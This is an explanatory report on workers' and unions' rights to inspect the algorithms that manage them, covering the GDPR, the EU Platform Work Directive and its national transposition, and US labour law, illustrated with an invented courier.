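# Workers' Rights to Inspect the Algorithms That Manage Them

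## Algorithmic management and what it would take to inspect it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of what managers do, such as assigning, pricing, monitoring and evaluating work. It is most developed on digital labour platforms, the companies that sell rides, deliveries or freelance services through an app or a website. According to Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions, platforms could not quickly match clients with workers or supervise large, scattered workforces without it. Warehouses, logistics firms and ordinary offices use it too. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, groups 15 uses into three types: instructing workers (drawing up schedules, assigning clients), monitoring them (logging their speed, their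 location or the tone of their calls) and evaluating them (setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, penalising poor work). Some of these tools do not use AI, so laws that regulate only AI do not cover them.

Workers seldom see how the software that manages them reaches its results. Data-protection law, labour law and newer rules for platforms now give some workers, or their unions and works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them), a right to find out. How useful that right is depends on what counts as inspection and what anyone can do afterwards.

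### A courier and her app

Marta, an invented courier, delivers meals by bicycle and has never spoken to a manager. When she logs on, the app offers her a delivery at €4.60 and gives her thirty seconds to accept. If she declines, the job goes to someone else and her acceptance rate falls. While she rides, the app tracks her location through her phone and compares her progress with an estimated arrival time. The customer rates her afterwards. The app combines the rating, her punctuality and her acceptance rate into a score, and couriers with high scores get first pick of the Friday-evening shifts. One morning she cannot log on, and she gets a message that the company has suspended her account for "irregular activity".

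The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* credits the Platform Work Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), with the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency. The directive distinguishes two kinds of system. An automated monitoring system tracks or evaluates workers' performance or activity, as the location tracker does. An automated decision-making system takes or supports decisions that significantly affect workers, such as pricing a single job or closing an account. Software that only recommends Marta's suspension to an employee, who then clicks "confirm", still counts because it supports the decision. The tracker feeds the score, so gaps in the tracking data can lead to bad decisions about her shifts.

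For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers on Chinese food-delivery platforms. They found that customers took a stopped dot on the map as a sign of laziness, though a slow restaurant or a second order might explain it. Couriers who knew this chose routes that looked right on the screen over routes that were physically better. The study cannot establish how common this is, because its 40 participants were volunteers recruited through social media. It does show that inspection is difficult because tracking data can be accurate and still mislead. A courier who obtained her own record would have to supply the missing reason for the delay herself.

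How hard a decision system is to describe depends on how it was built. Some systems follow fixed rules of the form "if X happens, then do Y", such as Eurofound's example of a rule that sends a job request to a worker within a mile of the client. Someone who can read the code can usually trace why such a system made a decision, but Marta cannot, because she has seen neither the rules nor the inputs. Other systems use models that a computer has fitted to past records. Such a model might use thousands of earlier deliveries to estimate the probability that Marta will complete a given job on time, and the app would then offer the job to the courier with the highest estimate.

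Some learned models are easier to explain than others. In a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, each input has one fixed weight, and an engineer can list the weights for inputs such as distance and past lateness. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Rain might count heavily against a courier with ten deliveries on record and hardly at all against a veteran, so no short list of weights can describe the model accurately. Eurofound warns that even developers can find the decisions of learned models hard to understand. Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 27% told the OECD that an inability to follow the tools' logic was a problem in their workplace.

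### Levels of access

At a minimum, Marta could learn that a scoring system exists. Telling her this would be a small burden on the company, and it would let her ask about her score. She still would not know how the score works or how it has affected her.

A fuller disclosure would name the system's main parameters and their relative weight. It might show, for example, that distance to the restaurant counts most in allocating jobs, followed by acceptance rate and then ratings. Marta could then judge whether turning down a badly paid job is worth the damage to her acceptance rate. She still could not tell whether the software had applied those weights to her correctly. If the system were a neural network, the published weights would be averages that might not fit her case. Companies also have a reason to keep the description general. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang,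 2026) points out that EU rules for online marketplaces require platforms to explain their main ranking parameters, but exempt them from disclosing details that would let people manipulate the rankings.

Marta can use her own data (the log of her locations, ratings, job offers and payments) to look for mistakes, such as a rating that belongs to another courier, and to work out what she earned per hour. The file does not show how she compares with anyone else. Wang describes freelancers who stop receiving invitations from clients. Demand may have fallen, clients may want something different, the worker's profile may have changed or the platform may have intervened, but the worker may see only that the invitations have stopped.

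An explanation of a single decision would help a courier most when she loses access to work. If the company writes that it suspended her for marking three orders as delivered while she was 400 metres from the address, she can reply that tall buildings throw off her phone's positioning. But she would not learn whether the company had let other couriers off for the same thing. Wang also observes that a worker who slowly becomes less visible across many searches has no single decision to point to. In that case, reviewers would need records that link changes in her ranking to dates, job categories and the work available at the time.

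Some suspicions concern whole groups of workers. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, reported frequent complaints that newcomers receive more orders and better pay than experienced workers. No courier could confirm this from her own file, but a few hundred couriers might if they combined theirs. Researchers have explored tools for doing this. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, refers to work on "sousveillance" tools, which workers use to monitor the software that manages them. Pooled records reveal patterns in what a system did, but not their cause. Newcomers might get more orders because the company favours them or because they ride in busier districts. Couriers who hand over their data may also differ from those who do not.

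An examiner could settle the question by entering two fictitious couriers who differ only in length of service and seeing which one gets the offer, or by reading the code to find out whether length of service enters the calculation. But the code of a learned model reveals little without the fitted weights, and a company may change its system soon after the test. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), drawing on the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, says the ideal of transparency rests on several flawed assumptions, including the belief that a system will stay unchanged while it is observed.

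Deeper access to an algorithm is not always more useful to the worker. A suspended courier, for example, would get more from a two-line explanation that she can dispute than from the source code.

### Two rules in the GDPR

Two provisions of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, protect both self-employed couriers and salaried office staff. Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on her. If the organisation takes automated decisions covered by Article 22, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it or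 if she has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let her reach a human being, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, so a company could argue that it may withhold this information if it can show that an employee genuinely considered the decision to suspend a worker.

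Legal scholars had disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that an average rating of 4.7 instead of 4.5 would have given Marta her pick of shifts.

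These rules are changing. The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making* on the legal-reference site EdLaw. In the EU, the Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study of the package by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. The researchers argue that employers would gain broader grounds to resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A company could also more easily defend an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. National governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital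 rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament was still discussing the package in November.

### Four conditions for oversight

Workers can hold all these rights and still have no oversight of the algorithms that manage them. Oversight is possible only if the information reaches the people it concerns, people can check and interpret it, and someone has the power to compel a change.

The consumer dispute behind the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling shows how easily the conditions fail. A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. This information was apparently wrong, since the operator had acted on the opposite result.

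A Vienna court then had to determine what the company must disclose, and decided it needed an expert to do so. The expert listed the claimant's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Few people could do much with such a file without help. Another Austrian court had already ruled against the company in a final decision in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcement concluded that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing further. More than five years after that decision, the Court of Justice was still ruling on what the company had to disclose to her. Marta would have no income from the app during a dispute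 that long.

### Four kinds of change

If someone does compel the company to act, it can change what it discloses, for example by adding a page to the app that lists the parameters behind the score. It can change the procedure around a decision, for example by having an employee hear Marta's side before any suspension. It can change the decision rule, for example by dropping acceptance rate from the score. Workers' pay or treatment can also change, for example if couriers earn more per hour or fewer of them lose their accounts by mistake.

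These changes are easy to confuse. A company can publish the page without changing the score, and an employee who reviews suspensions can approve every one. Dropping acceptance rate changes the rule, but Marta's income may not move if the company cuts the price per delivery in the same month, or if another input, such as hours online, has the same effect on the score. The evidence needed depends on the type of change. Published terms are enough to establish a new disclosure or procedure on paper. Establishing that a rule has changed requires tests or pooled data from before and after. Establishing that workers are better off requires their pay or suspension records, preferably alongside those of similar workers unaffected by the change.

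### The case against relying on disclosure

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), whose discussion includes government policymaking, credits disclosure with promoting accountability, improving decisions, exposing and so deterring bias, and enabling people to challenge errors. Sceptics mostly share those aims but doubt that disclosure alone achieves them. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency technologies, Amitai Etzioni saw little evidence that transparency is an effective way to hold anyone to account. He thought it could complement regulation but never replace it, because it relies on citizens to demand and analyse data, and they lack the time and resources to do so.

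Understanding what is disclosed is a separate obstacle. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the software that Canada uses to sort visa applications, argues that disclosure does not straightforwardly lead to understanding, and that the people affected have to make sense of outcomes together. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* cites research in which information overload made people worse at detecting a system's errors.

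*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps that can make disclosure rules fail. The paper is about rules on AI training data, but much of its evidence comes from food labels in the United States. A specification gap exists when the law requires information that cannot serve its stated goal. For example, a duty to list parameters would not help detect discrimination among couriers, since that takes data on many of them. An enforcement gap exists when nobody checks what is disclosed. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency secured two court injunctions for misleading labels. An impact gap exists when accurate disclosure does not have the intended effect. Home-loan borrowers,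 for instance, face some 50 different forms and cannot absorb them. When food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them began listing it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

Marta's position differs from a food shopper's. A shopper who understands a label can buy another brand, and labelling laws rely on that pressure. A courier may have only one or two other apps to turn to, with much the same software, so disclosure is weaker in her case. But she has colleagues and perhaps a union. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries, such as journalists and academics, who can analyse what individuals cannot. A union with a data analyst could do this and also bargain. *SoK* also notes, as an exception to the sceptics' rule, that transparency can help people get round corrupt official audits in countries without effective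 accountability rules. On this reasoning, the parameter list that Marta scrolls past on her phone would be much more useful to a union that could compare it with the records of 300 couriers and take the discrepancies to a labour court.

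## What the EU Platform Work Directive lets workers see

The GDPR protects Marta as a person whose data a company holds, and the Platform Work Directive adds rights for people who work through an app. These rights are in Articles 7 to 15, a chapter on algorithmic management, and most of them cover everyone performing platform work, whether employed or self-employed. But a directive binds companies only after a member state writes it into national law, a step called transposition. The deadline was 2 December 2026 and 23 of the 27 member states missed it, so in most of the EU a courier cannot yet enforce these articles against a platform.

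### Forbidden data and risk assessments

Article 7 forbids some uses of data. A platform's automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or her private conversations, including messages to other couriers and her union. They may not predict whether she will go on strike, or infer her ethnicity, migration status, health or sexual orientation. The app may collect data about Marta only while she is working or offering to work, so its location tracker has to stop when she logs off. These bans apply from the start of recruitment and cover even systems that affect her only slightly.

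Platforms may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces or fingerprints. They may still verify that she is who she claims to be, according to Wray (2026) in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide to transposition from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). An app could presumably still match her selfie with the photograph on her account. Platform workers often have no real choice about agreeing to data processing, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the directive's articles. Wray concedes that someone could dismiss this as a statement of principle, but that argument looks weak because Article 7 contains no exception for consent.

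Article 8 covers data-protection impact assessments, in which an organisation describes how it uses personal data, how this could harm people and what it will do about it. The GDPR requires one when the risk is likely to be high, and the directive always treats the automated management of platform workers as high-risk. A platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives, then give the finished assessment to the representatives, but it need not give Marta a copy. Wray notes that the GDPR lets a company decide whom to consult and doesn't require it to share the document with them. He reads the directive as requiring platforms to assess systems already in use when the national law takes effect, and to reassess them when the risks change. For a union, the assessment may be a better starting point than the notices its members receive, because it has to cover risks as well as features.

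### What platforms must explain in advance

Article 9 sets out the main disclosure duty. For a monitoring system, such as a location tracker, the platform must disclose what data the system collects, what it evaluates, why and how it does so, and who receives the data. The disclosure must cover customer ratings and data transfers to other companies in the platform's group.

For a decision-making system, the platform must name the kinds of decision the system takes or supports and the categories of data it uses. It must also disclose "the main parameters" and their relative importance, including how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the result. Marta's platform would have to tell her that her shift score combines ratings, punctuality and acceptance rate, which of these counts most, and how declining a job affects the score. The platform must also state its grounds for suspending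 accounts or refusing to pay for work. Wray reads this as a duty to publish the grounds beforehand, so that workers know the rules before the platform punishes them for a breach.

The platform must provide the information in writing and in plain language, but the timing and level of detail depend on who receives it. Workers receive a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version. Workers' representatives receive the detailed version without asking, before the platform starts using the system. Job applicants receive a short account of any system used in recruitment before the process begins. Authorities can demand the full details at any time.

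Article 9 does not require a platform to hand over the formula, the weights of a trained model or the source code. It also does not require figures on how often the system makes mistakes or how its results differ between groups of workers.

How much a platform must reveal therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "main parameters", which the directive does not define. On a narrow reading, a platform whose software uses 200 inputs could name three of them, or rank those three without saying that the first counts for 80% of the score. The article's wording suggests that platforms must disclose more, because a bare ranking would not tell Marta how her behaviour influences the decision. She would need to know at least that declining jobs lowers her score, and probably whether one refusal matters or only a pattern of them.

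The EU's rules for online marketplaces also support a fuller reading of Article 9. Those rules use the same phrase but, as Wang observes, let companies withhold details that would help people manipulate rankings. Article 9 contains no such exemption. In response, a platform could cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a company can explain an automated decision properly without giving the formula. National courts may well compromise by requiring platforms to disclose the direction and rough size of each major effect, but not the exact weights.

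Wray points to a separate duty to disclose every category of automated decision that affects workers "in any manner". A platform therefore cannot omit a type of decision by calling it insignificant. However, it only has to name the category for minor decisions, because the duty to explain parameters applies to systems that affect workers significantly.

Article 9 also lets Marta take her data elsewhere, including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if she asks, send the data directly to a third party, such as a union's analyst. The equivalent GDPR right, as Wray notes, covers only data that the person supplied herself, so a platform could argue that it excludes customers' ratings. Article 17 requires a platform to tell representatives, on request, the average weekly hours and average income of people who work through it regularly. A union could compare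 those averages with its members' records.

### Evaluating what the software has done

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual automated decisions have affected the people who work through them, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Of the directive's provisions, this one comes closest to addressing suspicions like the one in India that newcomers get better orders than veterans, because the platform holds every courier's records and can compare them.

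Wray reports that the Commission's expert group on transposition suggested using a representative sample of decisions because checking every one would be impractical. Workers' representatives must receive "information on the evaluation", and workers and authorities can request it. The article does not require platforms to give them the underlying records. A union that doubted the choice of sample would have to object while taking part in the evaluation, or go to an authority or a court. A platform that became subject to the rule in December 2026 could take until December 2028 to finish its first evaluation, a year before the Commission must review the whole directive.

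If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", modifying the system or ceasing to use it. The directive can therefore require a change to the decision rule itself, which disclosure alone does not. But the platform carries out the evaluation and is the first to judge what is appropriate.

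Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these employees from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, which is sensible because managers might resent an employee who kept reversing suspensions. But Article 10 sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and does not require a record of what the employee looked at. An employee who approves every recommendation after a few seconds arguably lacks real authority over the decision, but someone would have to prove that.

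### One suspension, with dates

If Marta's country has copied the directive word for word and her platform suspends her with immediate effect on Monday 1 March 2027, Article 11 sets several deadlines.

- **1 March.** The platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also give her access to a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and the reasons.
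- **4 March.** She asks for a review. A representative can make the request for her if national law or practice allows it.
- **15 March.** If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must have put it right by now. Article 11 allows two weeks, counted from the adoption of the original decision.
- **18 March.** The platform must have sent her a precise, substantiated written reply. This deadline also allows two weeks, but counted from receipt of her request.

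The platform may therefore have to correct the suspension before its answer is due. If Marta waited until 16 March to ask for a review, the deadline for correction would already have passed. The obligation arises from the infringement itself, so a company cannot safely wait for a complaint before it looks for mistakes. If it can no longer correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. In either case, it must also take the steps needed to prevent similar decisions, including changing the software or ceasing to use it where appropriate. If tall buildings had distorted Marta's location data and the software had treated this as proof of fraud, restoring her account would not be enough, because other couriers on the same street would face the same risk.

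Article 11 does not require the platform to restore a suspended worker's account or pay her while it reviews the suspension. Nor does it require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended her. The platform must correct a decision that "infringes the rights" of the worker, but this may not cover every mistake. For example, whether an honest misreading of location data infringes a right could depend on her contract and on national law.

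Errors of this kind seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures suggest that many couriers would have grounds to use Article 11, but they cannot show what the article would achieve, because Texas has no equivalent.

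Workers have a right to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. Platforms must give written reasons for suspensions, payment refusals, changes in contractual status and other decisions on essential matters. Wray points to a recital that includes "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions" and applies it to shadow-banning, in which a platform leaves a worker's account open but stops offering her work. This partly addresses Wang's concern that freelancers who slowly lose visibility have no single decision to challenge. They would still have to notice the pattern and persuade the platform that it amounted to a decision.

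The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive where data protection is at stake. Fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Safety, consultation and a paid expert

Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems create risks of accidents or of psychological or physical strain, and to take preventive measures. It also bars them from using the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. An acceptance rate that decides who gets work could also fall under the article, because it may put similar pressure on workers.

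Under Article 13, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions "likely to lead to" a new automated system or a substantial change in how one is used. Wray takes this wording to mean that consultation must come before the change. The representatives may choose an expert to help them if they need one to examine the proposal and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. If there are no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform the workers directly in writing, but nobody then has a right to be consulted.

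The right to an expert covers only the consultation, so a union that receives a detailed parameter list under Article 9 has to find its own analyst to interpret it. Wray wants national laws to provide a paid expert for all the algorithmic rights.

The 250-worker threshold may also cause disputes. Wray interprets it as counting only people the platform employs. On that reading, a company with 60 office staff and 5,000 self-employed couriers would not have to pay.

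### Who gets less

How much people can see depends most on their employment status. Article 15 gives representatives of the self-employed only some of the rights that workers' representatives have, and only on matters of personal data.

| Right | Employed platform workers | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain data (Art. 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment sent to representatives (Art. 8) | Yes | Yes, on personal data |
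| Parameters and grounds for suspension (Art. 9) | Yes | Yes |
| Representatives take part in the evaluation (Art. 10) | Yes | No |
| Representatives receive information on the evaluation (Art. 10) | Yes | Yes, on personal data |
| Human decision on suspension (Art. 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review (Art. 11) | Yes | Yes, except business users |
| Safety assessment and ban on undue pressure (Art. 12) | Yes | No |
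| Consultation and expert (Art. 13) | Yes | No |

If Marta is self-employed, she can learn how the shift score works, but the directive doesn't give her union a right to be consulted before the platform changes it. In some countries the union may not qualify as her representative, since the directive leaves that to national law and practice. Wray cites the labour lawyers Nicola Countouris and Silvia Rainone, who argue that denying people collective bargaining because of their contractual status breaches international labour law.

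Marta could also use the directive to claim that she is an employee. Courts must presume that a person is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. The relevant facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making systems. Marta could use the parameters disclosed under Article 9 as evidence that the app controls her, and if she won, her representatives would gain the rights in Article 13.

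Some self-employed people also lose the right to an explanation and a review. Article 11 excludes anyone who is a "business user" under Regulation 2019/1150, the EU's law on fairness between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. Broadly, a business user is someone acting professionally who offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through a marketplace app is probably one. A courier whose platform sets the price and sells the delivery itself is harder to classify. Business users can still rely on the regulation's own rules on reasons for suspension and on complaints, but they cannot invoke Article 11's two-week deadlines.

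Under the directive, people who work for a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly, but the subcontractor may be unable to explain software that it does not run. Wray says the platform and the subcontractor would have to share the response to a request for review. People who work without their own registered account, often because they lack residence papers, fall outside the directive in the Commission's view. The directive applies only to digital labour platforms, so it does not cover a warehouse employee whose scanner sets her pace. The ETUC guide urges governments to extend the algorithmic rights to all workers.

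### The dispute over the wording

Companies had another chance to narrow these duties when member states drafted their national laws. In Estonia, the delivery company Wolt (2026) submitted its objections to a draft law on 26 March. The public broadcaster ERR described them alongside the views of unions and employers in *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*.

In its broadest request, Wolt asked to be exempt wherever compliance would breach trade secrets, reveal confidential pricing logic or undermine fraud prevention. The fraud concern has some merit, since a dishonest courier who knew that a third false delivery report triggered a suspension might stop at two. But a platform could probably state the ground for suspension without publishing the threshold. The pricing exemption is much harder to reconcile with the directive, which expressly lists the pricing of individual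 jobs among the decisions it covers. It would also hide what many couriers most want to understand. The directive deals with confidentiality later, in court proceedings, where Article 21 lets courts order companies to disclose confidential evidence under safeguards.

Wolt also objected to a requirement for "continuous" human oversight and proposed "regular" oversight at set intervals. The objection was reasonable as a point of drafting, because the directive does not use the word "continuous". But according to Wray, the Commission's expert group still expects active monitoring, with people intervening when necessary. Occasional checks might not meet that standard.

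As ERR described it, the Estonian draft required platforms to modify or discontinue a decision-making process whenever one of its decisions violated a worker's rights. The directive requires this only "if appropriate". Wolt wanted an even weaker rule, under which platforms would have to modify the process only after other measures had failed. A platform could then compensate one courier after another for a long time without fixing the cause.

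Wolt asked for permission to process data on emotional state, private communications and off-duty activity where necessary to obey public authorities, prevent crime or survey workers. It said such data helped keep customers and workers safe. Article 7 contains none of these exceptions. Wolt also wanted to delete an example of undue pressure: automatic penalties for refusing tasks, where these in effect force people to work when they need rest. Marta's acceptance rate could be such a penalty.

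Estonian unions thought the draft too weak. Kaia Vask, who chairs their confederation, said it did not specify penalties for violations. The unions also objected that the duty to inform workers about automated systems covered only those with employment contracts. The directive allows that limit for notice of planned changes (Article 14) but not for information on parameters (Article 9). The unions wanted all platform workers to be able to report safety problems, violence and harassment. Employers replied that Estonia should do only the minimum the directive requires and add exceptions to protect confidential information and prevent fraud. An association of technology companies complained about ambiguous terms, which it expected to cause legal disputes.

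### Four countries on time

Haász (2026), summarising an EUobserver survey for the Hungarian news site 444, reported that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met the deadline. About ten other states had finished consulting unions and employers or published work plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

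Estonia's government aimed for a minimal transposition of the directive, according to Baltic News' *Bolt*. The economics ministry expected the draft to have no significant effect on the business models of Bolt and Wolt, ERR's *Bolt* reports. The March draft required humans to make important decisions about accounts, let workers demand explanations and challenge decisions, and banned software that analyses emotions from faces or voices. In August, with the bill pending, Bolt and Wolt said they expected to carry on much as before. According to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026), a November article in a Russian-language business paper, the new law obliges platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them.

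Before the directive, a 2022 Italian decree required all employers, not only platforms, to inform workers about automated systems that manage or monitor them. A 2023 amendment narrowed this duty to fully automated systems. The directive also covers software that only supports a human decision, so it requires more of platforms than the amended Italian rule.

Lithuania's parliament passed its changes to implement the directive on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, a parliamentary press release carried by ELTA. The directive required national laws to be in force by 2 December, but 15min's *Nuo sausio* dates the changes from January. Platforms must provide human oversight of automated decisions, and workers can obtain more information about how the systems affect them. The chair of parliament's human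 rights committee said the package went slightly beyond the minimum. Savickas (2026) reported in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* that the government had argued in the summer over whether a human or software should set the price of a ride or delivery.

Slovakia's president signed the law in October. Platforms there must register their activity with the labour inspectorate and supply data on worker numbers, income and working time, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). The inspectorate could use these figures to choose which companies to investigate, but they would not show how an app allocates orders.

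### Why the others are late

Disagreement between employers and unions is one of several causes of the delays. When the Finnish government opened a consultation in July, it acknowledged that a working group of officials, employers and unions had been unable to agree on a draft (Valtioneuvosto, *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle*, 2026). Annika Rönni-Sällinen, who leads the service workers' union PAM, said the draft seemed designed to include the directive's requirements without really changing anything. Couriers would still bear the risks of illness and injury, she said in a press release (quoted in Demokraatti, *PAM kritisoi lakiluonnosta*, 2026). The government submitted its bill only on 5 November (Tiedonantaja, *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi*, 2026).

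Czechia's bill reached its final round in the lower house in late November, as Novinky's *Zákon o platformové práci se ve Sněmovně přiblížil ke schválení* (2026) reported. Other countries were further behind. France's labour minister had said France would miss the deadline, and eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

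On deadline day the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing a directive that protects whistleblowers. The fine came more than three years after the deadline, so this route is unlikely to bring couriers quick results.

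Unions also worry about what the late laws will contain, and warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers*). Article 26 forbids governments from using the directive as a reason to lower platform workers' existing protection.

### What workers can use meanwhile

A courier cannot normally enforce the directive against a private platform if her country has missed the deadline for transposing it into national law. Under long-standing case law of the Court of Justice, people can rely on an untransposed directive against the state but not against a company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A worker who suffers a loss because her government was late may also be able to sue it for damages, though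 the conditions are demanding.

The GDPR remains the more practical tool. Its rights of access and challenge apply even if Marta's country has done nothing to implement the directive. The Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated dismissals of drivers without needing the directive. But the GDPR does not entitle her union to consultation, a paid expert or an evaluation every two years. Those depend on national law, either a future law implementing the directive or existing protections for employees.

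### Rules beyond the EU

In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work, which binds only countries that ratify it. The ILO secretariat's proposals for the negotiations partly overlapped with Articles 9 and 11 of the directive. Platforms would have to tell workers that they used automated systems and how far these affected working conditions or access to work, and workers could obtain written explanations and human review of certain decisions. The proposals did not include the directive's duty to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, so Marta would learn that software affects her shifts, but not necessarily that her acceptance rate counts for more than her ratings.

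The Indian state of Karnataka passed a law on the welfare of platform-based gig workers in 2025. Companies must tell workers how to request information about automated systems that affect matters such as fares, earnings and customer feedback. Article 9 of the EU directive requires platforms to provide their explanation by a worker's first day, without waiting for a request. The Karnataka law is stronger in one respect, because a company must normally give written reasons and 14 days' notice before it ends a worker's engagement, while the directive lets a platform give its reasons on the day of dismissal.

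## Information rights of unions and works councils in law

Software also manages many people in ordinary workplaces, which the Platform Work Directive does not cover. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution calling for a wider law, cites survey figures from 2024 showing that a computer program monitored the performance of 26.5% of EU workers and a computer system allocated tasks to 27.4%. Apart from the GDPR, these workers depend mainly on the information rights that labour law gives their unions and works councils.

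Suppose a company wants to give new scanners to its pickers, the staff who fetch goods from the shelves. The scanners' software sets a target time for each item, ranks the pickers every week and suggests which of them supervisors should warn. How much the pickers' representatives can learn about the software, and whether they can stop it, depends largely on the country.

### The American duty to supply information

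In the United States, a union's right to information follows from the employer's duty to bargain. Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 statute that governs most private-sector labour relations, forbids an employer to refuse to bargain with the union that represents its employees. The act does not mention information, but the Supreme Court read a duty to provide it into the act in *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), after a company told its union that it could not afford a pay rise and then refused to show any figures.

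*NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967) extended the duty to grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken the collective agreement. A union had noticed machinery leaving the plant and asked where it was going and why. The Court held that the union needed to show only that the information was probably relevant, not that the company had broken the agreement.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act, presumes information is relevant if it concerns the pay, hours or working conditions of the employees the union represents. In the warehouse, this would cover the pickers' target times, their rankings and the warnings they received. It would probably also cover the method for setting the targets, since pickers can lose their jobs for missing them. The presumption does not cover the company's contract with the software supplier or tests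 of the product at other warehouses. The union would have to explain why it needed those, for example because three members were contesting warnings that relied on the software.

Recent rulings apply the duty to other workplace records. In May the NLRB (2026) found that Magic City Casino in Miami had broken the law by refusing to let a union watch surveillance footage of a staff meeting where an incident had led the casino to discipline two employees. An employer cannot ignore a request because it is too broad. Another NLRB ruling requires the employer to supply whatever part is relevant and to tell the union if the information does not exist. Under older Board decisions, a warehouse company that does not know how a supplier's software calculates a target would have to make a reasonable effort to find out. The company could also object that the information is confidential, as the employer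 did in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, a Supreme Court case about aptitude tests.

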